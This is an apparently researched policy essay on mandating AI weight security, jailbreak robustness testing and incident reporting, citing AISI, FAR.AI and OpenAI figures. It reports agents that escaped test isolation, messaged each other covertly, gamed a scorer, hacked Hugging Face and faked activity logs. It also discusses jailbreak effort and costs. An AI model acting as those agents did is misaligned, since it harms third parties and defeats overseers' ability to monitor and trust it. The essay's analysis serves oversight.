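An auditor can verify that a developer has its controls in place by counting the copies of the weights, comparing the list of people with access against the logs, and checking that staff use hardware security keys. But the auditor can't tell from these checks whether the controls would stop a determined attacker. The US government tests cars by crashing them, whereas a controls audit is more like checking that the airbag is installed.

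RAND's researchers warned that their lists of controls were "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Part of the reason is that strength in one place doesn't compensate for weakness in another. A developer could guard its data centre perfectly and still lose the weights through a bribed employee or a forgotten copy on a less secure server. Attackers may also use methods that defenders don't know about.

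A developer could report no thefts for five years even though a foreign agency already had its weights. According to RAND, most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone finds them, and many of its national security interviewees said the vast majority of top state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Regulators might try to measure protection by how much an attack would cost. RAND gives the example of a vulnerability in the Chrome browser, which it estimates costs $500,000 to buy or develop. But an intelligence agency that has already paid for one can use it again, so the extra cost of attacking another company may be small. A standard that required developers to make theft cost $10 million could therefore badly overstate their protection against the attackers who matter most.

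That leaves attack exercises. Nevo proposes that the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins, deception and employees' credentials. These exercises are probably the closest available equivalent of a crash test, but they would produce few results. By the earlier formula for clean trials, four clean exercises in a year would rule out, with 95% confidence, only attack success rates above about 53%. Three years of clean exercises would lower that threshold to about 22%.

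Testers can also report how far they got and which defence stopped them, as well as whether they succeeded, so a good exercise is more informative than this calculation implies. But the calculation may also overstate what an exercise shows, because developers change their systems between exercises and a foreign agency may have tools that American testers lack.

RAND's levels also leave the required success rate vague. SL3 and SL4 systems should "likely" thwart their attackers, while SL5 systems need only plausibly thwart most operations. If a system stops 90% of state operations and faces five independent ones in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. A legal standard would need to specify how many attacks a developer must withstand and over what period.

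### A sample mandate

A mandate should cover only closed models with dangerous capabilities, since guarding published weights is pointless. The terms below are illustrative, and each deadline depends on the regulator publishing the test in time.

| | SL3 version | SL5 version |
|---|---|---|
| Required result | A crime syndicate or rogue employee cannot take a usable copy of the weights | A state's top-priority operation cannot take one |
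| Deadline | January 1, 2029, with the test published a year earlier | January 1, 2031, with the test published two years earlier |
| Test | Annual controls audit and a three-month attack exercise, starting with an ordinary employee's access | Controls audit, measured cap on outgoing data, and quarterly attack exercises |
| Checker | Testing firm chosen by the regulator and paid by the developer | Defence and intelligence agencies |

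For SL3, auditors could build a fairly repeatable checklist from existing standards. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers protect unreleased weights using NIST's general cybersecurity framework, its stricter SP 800-172, or the high-impact baseline of its control catalogue. RAND's SL3 already includes NIST's SP 800-171. Attack exercises are less repeatable because two teams will find different weaknesses. The regulator could make the results more consistent by fixing the team's budget, time and starting access. It could also plant a dummy file the size of the real weights and fail the developer if the team got the file out.

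The SL3 exercise should also be reasonably valid, since commercial testers can imitate criminals and insiders much better than they can imitate a major intelligence agency. But it tests only one way of copying a capability, which is stealing the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that the ideas behind a model are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that some can be passed on in a short conversation. A competitor could also train an imitation on the model's answers.

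A developer could game the test by securing the machines auditors visit while researchers keep copies of the weights elsewhere, so testers would need to search the whole company and choose their own dates. Developers have a clear engineering path to SL3, which relies largely on existing products and practices. Outside testers also exist, but the regulator should choose them so that they don't depend on the developer for repeat business. For help designing the test, regulators could draw on the national security community, which Schuett and colleagues suggest using to specify security requirements. SL4 is the obvious next requirement when attackers improve.

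SL3 is therefore ready for a mandate. If Thiergart's 2025 estimate was roughly right, the mandate would force little new technology at the leading companies, so for them it would resemble a best-available rule. It would mainly affect developers that lag behind. The mandate should require the attack exercise, because checking only the list of controls would make it a process duty.

SL5 does much worse on the same test. There is no agreed threshold for meeting it, and experts disagree about whether the proposed controls would work. Developers could also adopt a weaker substitute and call it SL5. The current draft replaces government clearances and accreditation with private versions, which shows how easily this could happen even when everyone is trying to be rigorous.

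The engineering needed for SL5 has not been fully worked out, especially for models with outside customers. RAND thought more research was needed before a developer could serve users at that level, and Thiergart left open in her talk whether a developer could keep running models at all. Only a few agencies could realistically test a company's defenses, and they would learn in detail how to break into the companies they tested. RAND warned that weights are much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services attack domestic targets, so companies might reasonably want legal limits on what information the testers could keep.

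Because SL5 is the top of RAND's scale, a regulator could raise the requirement only by updating the description of the attacker.

### Whether SL5 is worth the cost

The usual objection to SL5 is that it costs too much and would slow research. Nevo puts the price of full-scale secure facilities at tens of billions of dollars. Under the draft standard, engineers couldn't write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave, and developers might be unable to train one model across several sites. Thiergart herself says that the strict compartmentalisation used in secret government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs". She also says that US security clearances are too slow for the industry and that top engineers don't want to move to data centres in the desert. If other countries imposed no such rules, their developers might catch up.

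Nevo replies that the United States should first develop the facilities and tools for SL5 without requiring developers to use them immediately. He argues that this wouldn't in itself slow AI progress. He also notes that a company falls behind its competitors if it alone spends heavily on security, which is a reason to impose the requirement on all of them, though an American rule can't bind foreign rivals. The SL5 draft is also designed to limit the damage to research by reserving the enclave for work that needs direct access to the weights. AI systems can run experiments more freely, in confined environments, on the wider isolated network.

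The optionality argument addresses the burden of operating under SL5 well, but it is weaker on the burden of preparing for it. Anthropic delayed its isolation project because it wanted the same resources for more immediate security work, so building the option competes with protecting today's models. The option may also be ready too late. Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, before the task force's target date. Even with the option ready, a six-month switch would come too late if the danger became clear only after a model was trained.

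Whether SL5 is unaffordable depends partly on who pays. Nevo envisages government-owned facilities built with public and private partners, which would shift much of the construction cost from developers to taxpayers. The productivity loss is harder to judge. Anthropic built its prototype to estimate that loss, but gave no figure in its October update.

SL5 as a complete result isn't ready for a mandate because experts can't agree on whether any system would pass. Under Judge Miller's view in the Chrysler case, a legislature could still set a deadline while the government developed the test, but the car industry needed a better dummy to measure forces that engineers already understood. Lawmakers could instead set deadlines for parts of SL5 that inspectors can check. They could require secure chip features in new purchases by a certain year, one accredited facility able to house a developer's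 most dangerous model, and a measured cap on data leaving the systems that hold models used only inside the company. They could also fund the first government attack exercises, without penalties for failure, to find out whether a fair pass mark is possible.

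## How well safeguards against misuse hold up

Testers can attack a model's safeguards far more often than they can attack a data centre, because they need only access to the model and software can send it thousands of requests a day. Regulators would therefore have many more test results for safeguards than for weight security, which is tested in only a few exercises a year. The safeguard results apply only while the developer controls the model, because a thief can run stolen weights without any safeguards.

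Developers and testers mainly report three quantities:

- the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that get a forbidden answer
- expert time, which is how long a skilled tester takes to find a universal jailbreak
- the false refusal rate, which is the share of legitimate requests that the safeguards wrongly block

No single number is enough to judge a safeguard. A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, but nobody would use it.

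### Why a low success rate isn't enough

An attacker who can try repeatedly can still be likely to succeed when each attempt has only a 0.1% chance. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 0.1%, the attacker has a 50% chance of at least one success in about 690 attempts and a 63% chance in 1,000. To hold the chance over 1,000 attempts to 1%, the developer would need to reduce p to about one in 100,000.

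Published attack data suggest that an attacker's odds of breaking a model's safeguards rise quickly with repeated attempts. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models and more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. AISI describes the harmful behaviours as vulnerabilities found in an exercise on AI agents with Gray Swan, a security company. If each one came from a single successful attempt, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded, and an attacker would have even odds of at least one success after 20 tries.

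Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from refusals and their later tries are probably better than their early ones. Developers can limit each attacker's tries by banning accounts that keep making suspicious requests. In some tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its September model, OpenAI now gives the attacker n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it resists all of them.

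Repetition can also help the defender. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so the effort required rises exponentially if the attacker needs a new jailbreak for each one. If each exchange got past the safeguards 80% of the time, an attacker would get through fifty in a row only about once in 70,000 attempts. But that assumes one block ends the whole attack. If the attacker can retry the blocked step, fifty exchanges take about 63 tries on average, which is little deterrent. The argument therefore depends on what the developer does after a block. It also doesn't apply to a universal jailbreak, which the attacker can reuse at every step.

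### What the UK institute found

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes two years of tests in which the institute's staff posed as attackers. In every system they tested, they found a universal jailbreak that drew out forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

AISI's testers tried to get help with biological misuse from two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and use a publicly known weakness in the earlier model's safeguards. Getting past the later model's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

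This comparison rests on one search on each of two models, and luck affects how long a search takes. If the two models were equally robust and a tester had the same chance of success in every hour of work, the later model would still appear at least 42 times harder to break about 2% of the time. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, especially as the earlier model was broken through a known weakness. However, AISI presented the pair as an example of progress, and it found that other recent models could still be broken with basic attacks that anyone could discover.

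The gaps between categories of request were also large. Davies (2025), the head of AISI's attack team, put the time needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. AISI suggests this is because developers build some monitoring for one category only, and because categories with few legitimate uses are easier to block. Even within one category, some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

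AISI also tested whether more capable models are harder to attack by comparing each model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with the average success rate of attacks taken from a public competition. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). With around twenty models, a correlation that weak could easily be due to chance, but a modest link is also possible. The result is still evidence against the idea that safeguards will improve on their own as models become more capable. AISI concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort and money a developer puts into its defences. This conclusion is encouraging for a mandate, because a law can change how much companies spend.

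The British government cautioned in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the AI Security Institute's tests are controlled and don't assess real-world risk. The institute also noted that a model's willingness to answer doesn't show that the answer is correct or that a novice could use it.

### Results from 2026

The 2026 results confirm that no tested system is immune, but the gaps between developers have become easier to see. That spring, Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking help from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to a *New York Times* article that The Star reprinted as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The Decoder identified the model as GPT-5.5 and reported that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including long, multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards,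 but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 much more heavily. It used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on one A100, a standard AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Four private testing companies also attacked the model for over a month. AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its tests, often within hours. OpenAI had given AISI's testers information that ordinary attackers lack, such as the exact policy wording and live feedback from the monitoring system. OpenAI worked to block each reported jailbreak before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

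FAR.AI (2026), in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, measured the cost of finding a jailbreak rather than the time it took. The security non-profit combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one of five areas, including biological, chemical and cyber threats. A universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find on xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search, at a cost of $14,200, found none on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

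| Tester | Model | Misuse tested | Effort to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Earlier model | Biological | 10 minutes |
| AISI | Model released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| AISI, reported by The Decoder | GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| AISI, reported by OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyber | Often within hours, in every round |
| FAR.AI | Grok 4.5 | Five areas | About $58 |
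| FAR.AI | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Five areas | About $278 |
| FAR.AI | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Five areas | None found for $14,200 |

The table shows two very different results for GPT-5.6 Sol. None of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks succeeded, which by the 3/n rule limits the success rate of similar attacks to about 0.2%. AISI repeatedly broke the same model. OpenAI's fixes before launch may explain part of the difference, but AISI also used skilled specialists who invented new attacks with inside information, while FAR.AI deliberately used a basic, public set. FAR.AI calls its test a floor, meaning that a model that fails is easy to break, but one that passes may still be broken by an expert.

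### What classifiers add, and what they cost

Most of the recent improvement comes from adding layers around the model. OpenAI trains GPT-5.6 to refuse dangerous requests, and then fast classifiers, models that sort content by topic, scan the conversation. In the two larger versions, some classifiers also monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If any classifier raises a flag, a slower reasoning model checks whether the answer breaks OpenAI's rules and, if so, blocks it.

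In OpenAI's tests on examples chosen to be difficult, this monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk material in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. On a separate set of severe biology requests, the model alone responded safely 94.3% of the time. If the monitor and the model made mistakes independently, only about 0.3% of dangerous biology requests would get past both. OpenAI trains the two layers separately to make their mistakes less likely to coincide. But attackers look for inputs that defeat every layer at once, so multiplying the two error rates greatly understates the risk from a determined attack.

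With blocking switched off, the best jailbreak from OpenAI's own automated search let the model solve 83.0% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10%, and after OpenAI added protections against that jailbreak, it solved none. That last result covers one attack OpenAI already knew about, and AISI's testers were finding others.

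False refusals have fallen at the same time. On harmless requests involving advanced biology, GPT-5.4 wrongly refused about 30%, GPT-5.5 about 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol about 1%. Across the three models, the rate of safe responses to severe requests fell from 96.1% to 94.3%. Most users would probably accept that trade, but it shows why a regulator should look at both numbers. These figures also leave out legitimate requests that the classifiers block. If one request in 10,000 is malicious and the classifiers wrongly block 1% of the rest, they block about 100 legitimate requests for every malicious one sent.

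OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra need similar care. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that gap may come from the choice of test. The system card notes that OpenAI designed a similar set of attacks to break earlier models, so those models were bound to score worse on it. If each try had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker facing the model alone would have about even odds of succeeding within eight tries, though the classifiers make a real attack harder.

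OpenAI described Astra as better at avoiding unnecessary refusals in its *Safety overview* (2026), but expected the safeguards at launch to cause more friction than it ultimately intended. Both can be true if the model refuses less while the systems monitoring it interrupt more. A limit on false refusals should therefore apply to the whole product, including the monitoring systems.

### A sample mandate

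A law could define the required result as a minimum amount of expert effort. The version below is only an illustration:

> From January 1, 2028, the developer of a closed model with dangerous biological capabilities must show that skilled testers cannot find a universal jailbreak for biological weapons requests within 100 hours of work. The regulator chooses three teams, and the model passes if at least two of them fail to find one. A jailbreak is universal if it produces accurate answers to three-quarters of a secret set of requests. The safeguards may block no more than 2% of legitimate biology questions. The regulator repeats the test every six months and before the release of any more capable model.

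One hundred hours is about 14 times the figure AISI published for the stronger of its two models, so the target would probably require substantial improvement. Biology is the best category to start with because it has the strongest defences and the fewest legitimate uses that look dangerous. Cybersecurity is harder because people defending a network need much of the same help as people attacking it. OpenAI gives vetted defenders a more permissive version of its models, so a cyber mandate would also have to specify which version it covers.

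Leaving out cybersecurity has a drawback. The Straits Times article *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reported in December that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to complete a simulated attack that AISI had spent five months building. AISI ran the model without its usual safeguards, so the result shows the capability that those safeguards must keep people from misusing.

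A required number of hours also makes more sense than a ban on jailbreaks. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and a second model, citing a US export-control directive. 0DIN, a company that tests AI models for weaknesses, attributed the directive to a jailbreak that had spread online days earlier. Before losing access, 0DIN had found 11 working jailbreaks in Fable 5, compared with 91 in Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 in Opus 4.7. It warned that 11 was a minimum because it hadn't finished testing. Those incomplete figures suggest that regulators may have acted against the most robust of the three models. If every system has jailbreaks, a rule triggered by any jailbreak would shut down all of them, or whichever one is in the news.

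Anthropic has since made Fable 5 available again and published an early draft of a scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is. OpenAI is also working with other companies on a common rating system. A regulator could use such a scale to decide which jailbreaks count, but it would want to check that the companies hadn't set the threshold to suit themselves.

### Would the test work?

The sample mandate does worst on repeatability. If the chance of finding a jailbreak is the same in every hour, the standard deviation of the time needed equals the average. The regulator would need about 100 teams to reduce the variation in the average to the 10% that NHTSA accepts from a crash-test dummy. A single team with 100 hours would pass a weak model, one that takes 50 hours to break on average, about 14% of the time, and fail a strong model, one that takes 200 hours, about 39% of the time. With three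 teams and a majority rule, those errors fall to about 5% and 34%.

That is still a lot of error for a developer with a strong model. The regulator could allow a retest or average the results of several exercises, but both options would also give weak models more chances. Differences in skill between teams make the problem worse, because the same model could look much weaker when a more skilled team attacks it. In FAR.AI's tests on Grok 4.5, random combinations of known techniques produced 63 universal jailbreaks in 1,000 attacks, while expert-guided combinations produced 385 in 500, a rate about twelve times higher.

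A test like this would almost certainly fail Judge Peck's definition in the Chrysler case, which required identical results under identical conditions. Regulators could make results more consistent by qualifying testers on a reference model with a known weakness and by giving every team the same tools and information. They could also run an automated search like FAR.AI's alongside the expert test. Fixed attacks are much more repeatable, but developers can prepare for them.

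The measure's validity is better than its repeatability but far from perfect. Expert hours measure how long it takes to find a jailbreak for the first time. Once somebody publishes it, the next attacker needs only minutes, so safety also depends on how quickly the developer fixes known jailbreaks. A well-funded group could also spend far more than 100 hours, which is two and a half weeks of work for one person. Attackers can also switch to a model with weaker safeguards. A mandate that covered only OpenAI and Anthropic would do little if attackers could get the same help from Grok or Gemini, which is a strong reason to apply it to every developer whose models reach the same level of capability.

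Developers could game the test by blocking the attacks they expect and little else, or by refusing anything related to biology. The secret requests and the limit on false refusals address those problems. But AISI's experience with GPT-5.5 showed that even when a developer is willing, testers may not be sure they have checked the version customers use.

The engineering path looks good because developers already use layered monitoring, and the time needed to break the best models rose from minutes to hours in half a year. FAR.AI's results suggest that some developers haven't adopted protections their competitors already have. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards sets a baseline of known attacks that any leading model should withstand. A law that adopted this standard would be a best-available rule, and regulators could probably enforce it soon. There is less evidence for the 100-hour target.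 No published test shows a model withstanding attacks for that long from a team like AISI's, though the target isn't obviously out of reach.

Independent checkers have little power. AISI has about 100 staff and can't compel companies to do anything. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, compared with the £360 million the British government has committed to AISI. The tests wouldn't need many people. Three teams each working 100 hours twice a year would spend 600 expert hours on each model, or about a third of one person's working year. Finding people with the right skills would be harder, since Davies's colleagues earn up to £145,000 while AI companies offer some of them millions.

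The required number of hours is easy to raise, but its meaning is hard to keep constant because attack tools improve. A model that holds out for 100 hours this year might last only 20 next year without any change to the model. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI has trained its own AI attacker, which could greatly increase what one expert can do in an hour. The law should therefore let testers use the best tools available on the day, and treat each pass as valid only until the next test. This leaves developers unsure what they will have to withstand in six months, the kind of uncertainty carmakers complained about in the 1970s. It is hard to avoid here because attackers won't limit themselves to last year's tools.

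Safeguard robustness is partly ready for a mandate. Lawmakers could now require safeguards to withstand a baseline of known attacks. They could also set the 100-hour target for biology, as Judge Miller's view would allow, but the regulator should use the first year of tests to learn how much the teams' results differ before anyone faces a penalty.

### Open-weight models

None of this works the same way for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Users can cheaply remove the refusals trained into these models and switch off any monitoring that came with them. Davies estimated that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Retesting every six months also wouldn't enforce repairs, because even if the regulator found that a model had become easy to attack, the developer couldn't fix the copies people had already downloaded.

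A mandate for open-weight models would have to apply before release and cover what the model can do once its safeguards are gone. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 AISI reported that this was effective and selective for open-weight models that work with proteins, but that it might not survive fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. A regulator could require testers to retrain the model on dangerous material with a fixed budget and check whether the capability returned. The mandate would then set the minimum budget that restoring the capability must take, and this minimum would need to be high because the developer gets only one chance to pass.

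If no developer could meet that standard, the rule would in effect ban publishing the weights of the most capable models. This would also affect people who use open models for legitimate research, which makes it a much bigger political decision than setting a robustness target for a company's chatbot.

Open-weight models also limit what a mandate for closed models can achieve. AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held across other kinds of misuse, strong safeguards on the leading closed models would delay wide access to a dangerous capability by less than a year. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer" in which governments and companies can prepare. Software companies might use those months to fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Safeguards currently work best against biological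 misuse, but preparing for a new biological threat would probably take longer.

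## Reporting incidents

Governments can use a delay like that only if they know which dangers to prepare for, and some of the earliest evidence will come from accidents inside AI companies. As of September 2026, no US federal law required those companies to report dangerous incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). California and the European Union do require reports, and New York will when the RAISE Act takes effect.

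A reporting duty has to specify which events count, who must look for them, how soon the developer must report, who receives the report and what that authority does next. The choice of events matters most. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) distinguishes harm events, which cause real-world harm, from near misses, which could have caused it but didn't. It found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. A law limited to harm events is easier to apply, but the authority then learns of a danger only after it has caused harm.

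### What three laws require

California's SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", according to the text in AGORA:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

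The first three kinds all require harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's best model, the developer wouldn't have to tell California under the first kind until somebody was injured. New York's RAISE Act uses the same four kinds, according to Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. An earlier version seems to have been much broader, since the National Law Review lists the theft or escape of weights and critical failures of a developer's controls without mentioning injury.

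| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Four kinds of incident, three of which require harm | The same four kinds |
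| Deadline | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is such a risk |
| Who receives the report | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Office of Emergency Services; urgent cases go to a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

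The Code of Practice gives its signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. New York allows 72 hours, but how strict that is depends largely on when the time starts to run. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), which covers the December 2025 version, New York's 72 hours run from the developer's determination that an incident occurred, while California's 15 days run from the incident's discovery. A developer may notice odd behaviour weeks before its lawyers determine that it meets a legal definition.

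California requires the report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Developers may amend a report when they learn more, but don't have to. The public can also file reports through the same Cal OES portal. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public will see only an anonymised yearly summary.

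None of this sets a minimum standard for detecting incidents. California requires large developers to describe how they identify incidents, and the EU requires developers to "keep track of" them, but a developer with poor monitoring could comply with either rule and still miss most incidents.

### The European definition

The Institute for Law & AI argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the EU's whole reporting duty depends on the definition of a "serious incident". The Act defines serious incidents only for AI systems, which someone can deploy for particular uses, and not for AI models, which are essentially sets of weights. Lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and reused the existing definition unchanged.

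That definition covers the four outcomes in the table, before the Code's addition. Suppose an AI model breaks into another company's computers and copies data. Nobody dies, the company isn't critical infrastructure, and there may be no sufficiently serious violation of fundamental rights. What remains is "serious harm to property", and for AI systems "property" appears to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, then, the developer has nothing to report. (SB 53 expressly counts intangible property, but only when the damage exceeds $1 billion.)

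The European Commission has tried to fix this through its guidelines, which extend serious incidents to "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure". The guidelines give "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters as an example. LawAI infers from the "self" that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. It also argues that excluding cyberattacks by models would defeat the purpose of the reporting duty, which is to warn regulators of systemic risks.

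This is a good argument, but neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court. Other legal scholars have also noticed the mismatch. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* concludes that lawmakers seem to have chosen to define a serious incident as a harm that has happened, although the rest of the Act deals with risk. *AI Act incident notification* finds that applying the term to general-purpose models contradicts the definition. The Commission's draft guidance on incidents doesn't help, because it covers only high-risk systems, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* points out. A developer would therefore have a respectable legal case for not reporting a cyberattack. But the Commission is the only enforcer, and a signatory to the Code that didn't report one would be breaking its own commitment.

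### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, shows how these duties work in practice. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a string of data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw couldn't be exploited. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes what happened next.

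OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from each other, but some found that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. From July 8, roughly 1,200 agents used it as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Many were trying to trick the automated scorer into passing them on impossible tasks. On July 11, agents began attacking Hugging Face, and about 700 took part. METR thinks they did this mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Activity had fallen sharply by July 13, after many of the agents' runs had ended.

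Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI concluded only on July 20, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its August technical report. It announced this the next day. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents were escaping their test environment, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. METR didn't examine OpenAI's own detection, which was outside the agreed scope.

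Only the Californian and European duties were in force in July, and California's SB 53 may not have applied. No injuries were reported, and no reported damage comes near $1 billion. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The remaining ground for a report is deception. The agents researched ways to fake, edit or delete the records of their own actions, and METR found successful faking, all of it small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception of the developer, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably doesn't apply. But OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the episode showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", which LawAI considers a judgment no developer can make with confidence. Public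 data also don't show whether the internal model mainly responsible was trained with enough computing power to count as a frontier model.

In Europe, the law's scope was a problem as well as its definitions. The AI Act applies mainly to models on the EU market, and OpenAI never intended to release the internal model. But GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part, and OpenAI released that model on July 9. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement was the more natural trigger for a report, which would then have to cover the internal model too. If only unreleased models had been involved, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that it didn't have to report to the AI Office.

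OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Both incidents happened before the Hugging Face attack but came to light after it. Hugging Face noticed its attackers within days and said so publicly, which gave OpenAI a reason to look, but a developer gets no such prompt when the victim notices nothing.

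California may now change its law. After Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review in September, an expert panel recommended widening the list of reportable incidents and cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A wider list would help more than a shorter deadline. Counting from July 20, OpenAI had until August 4 under a 15-day rule and until July 22 under a 48-hour rule. It made its public announcement on July 21, before either deadline. If a developer learned in August of a break-in its agents had carried out in June, the authority would hear about it 13 days sooner under the shorter deadline, but still roughly two months late.

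### What it takes to investigate

After an incident is reported, someone has to find out what happened, and in the Hugging Face case that took considerable work. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices between July 29 and August 16. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and the contents of the message board. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". METR took no fee, but it estimates that it used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free.

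Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, cites the cost of this investigation in arguing that AI oversight may be too expensive. That cost is small for a developer, at 0.08% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in California's top tier. It would be a much bigger burden for a public agency, since 25 investigations at this price would use up the roughly $10 million that the American AI testing centre was due to receive in 2026. Most incidents would be far simpler than one involving 1,200 agents, but a regulator would still need to make developers pay or choose its cases carefully.

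Independence is a harder problem than cost. OpenAI set the period METR could examine, excluded earlier incidents during training and its own planned remedies, and could redact any non-public information. METR says the report notes anything else important that OpenAI removed, and praises the company's openness. It also admits that, while editing, it was aware that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, though it stands by its conclusions. METR wants investigators to be able to rerun the models involved, interview staff, read complete transcripts and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A voluntary arrangement is unlikely to provide all of that every time.

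SB 53 doesn't authorise the Office of Emergency Services to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report, or to pass a report to other developers exposed to the same failure. LawAI recommends giving the office power to compel records and testimony, bring in outside experts and send confidential warnings to other companies. Newsom's panel went further, proposing that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

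### Why fewer reports may not mean fewer incidents

If a legislature required developers to have fewer incidents each year, a developer's reports could rise even while it was complying. The number of reports equals the number of incidents, times the share the developer detects, times the share of those it reports. Suppose a developer has 100 incidents in a year, detects 30% of them and reports 90% of those, which makes 27 reports. The next year it has 70 incidents, but better monitoring catches 60% of them. If it still reports 90% of those, it files about 38 reports, 40% more than the year before, although incidents fell by 30%.

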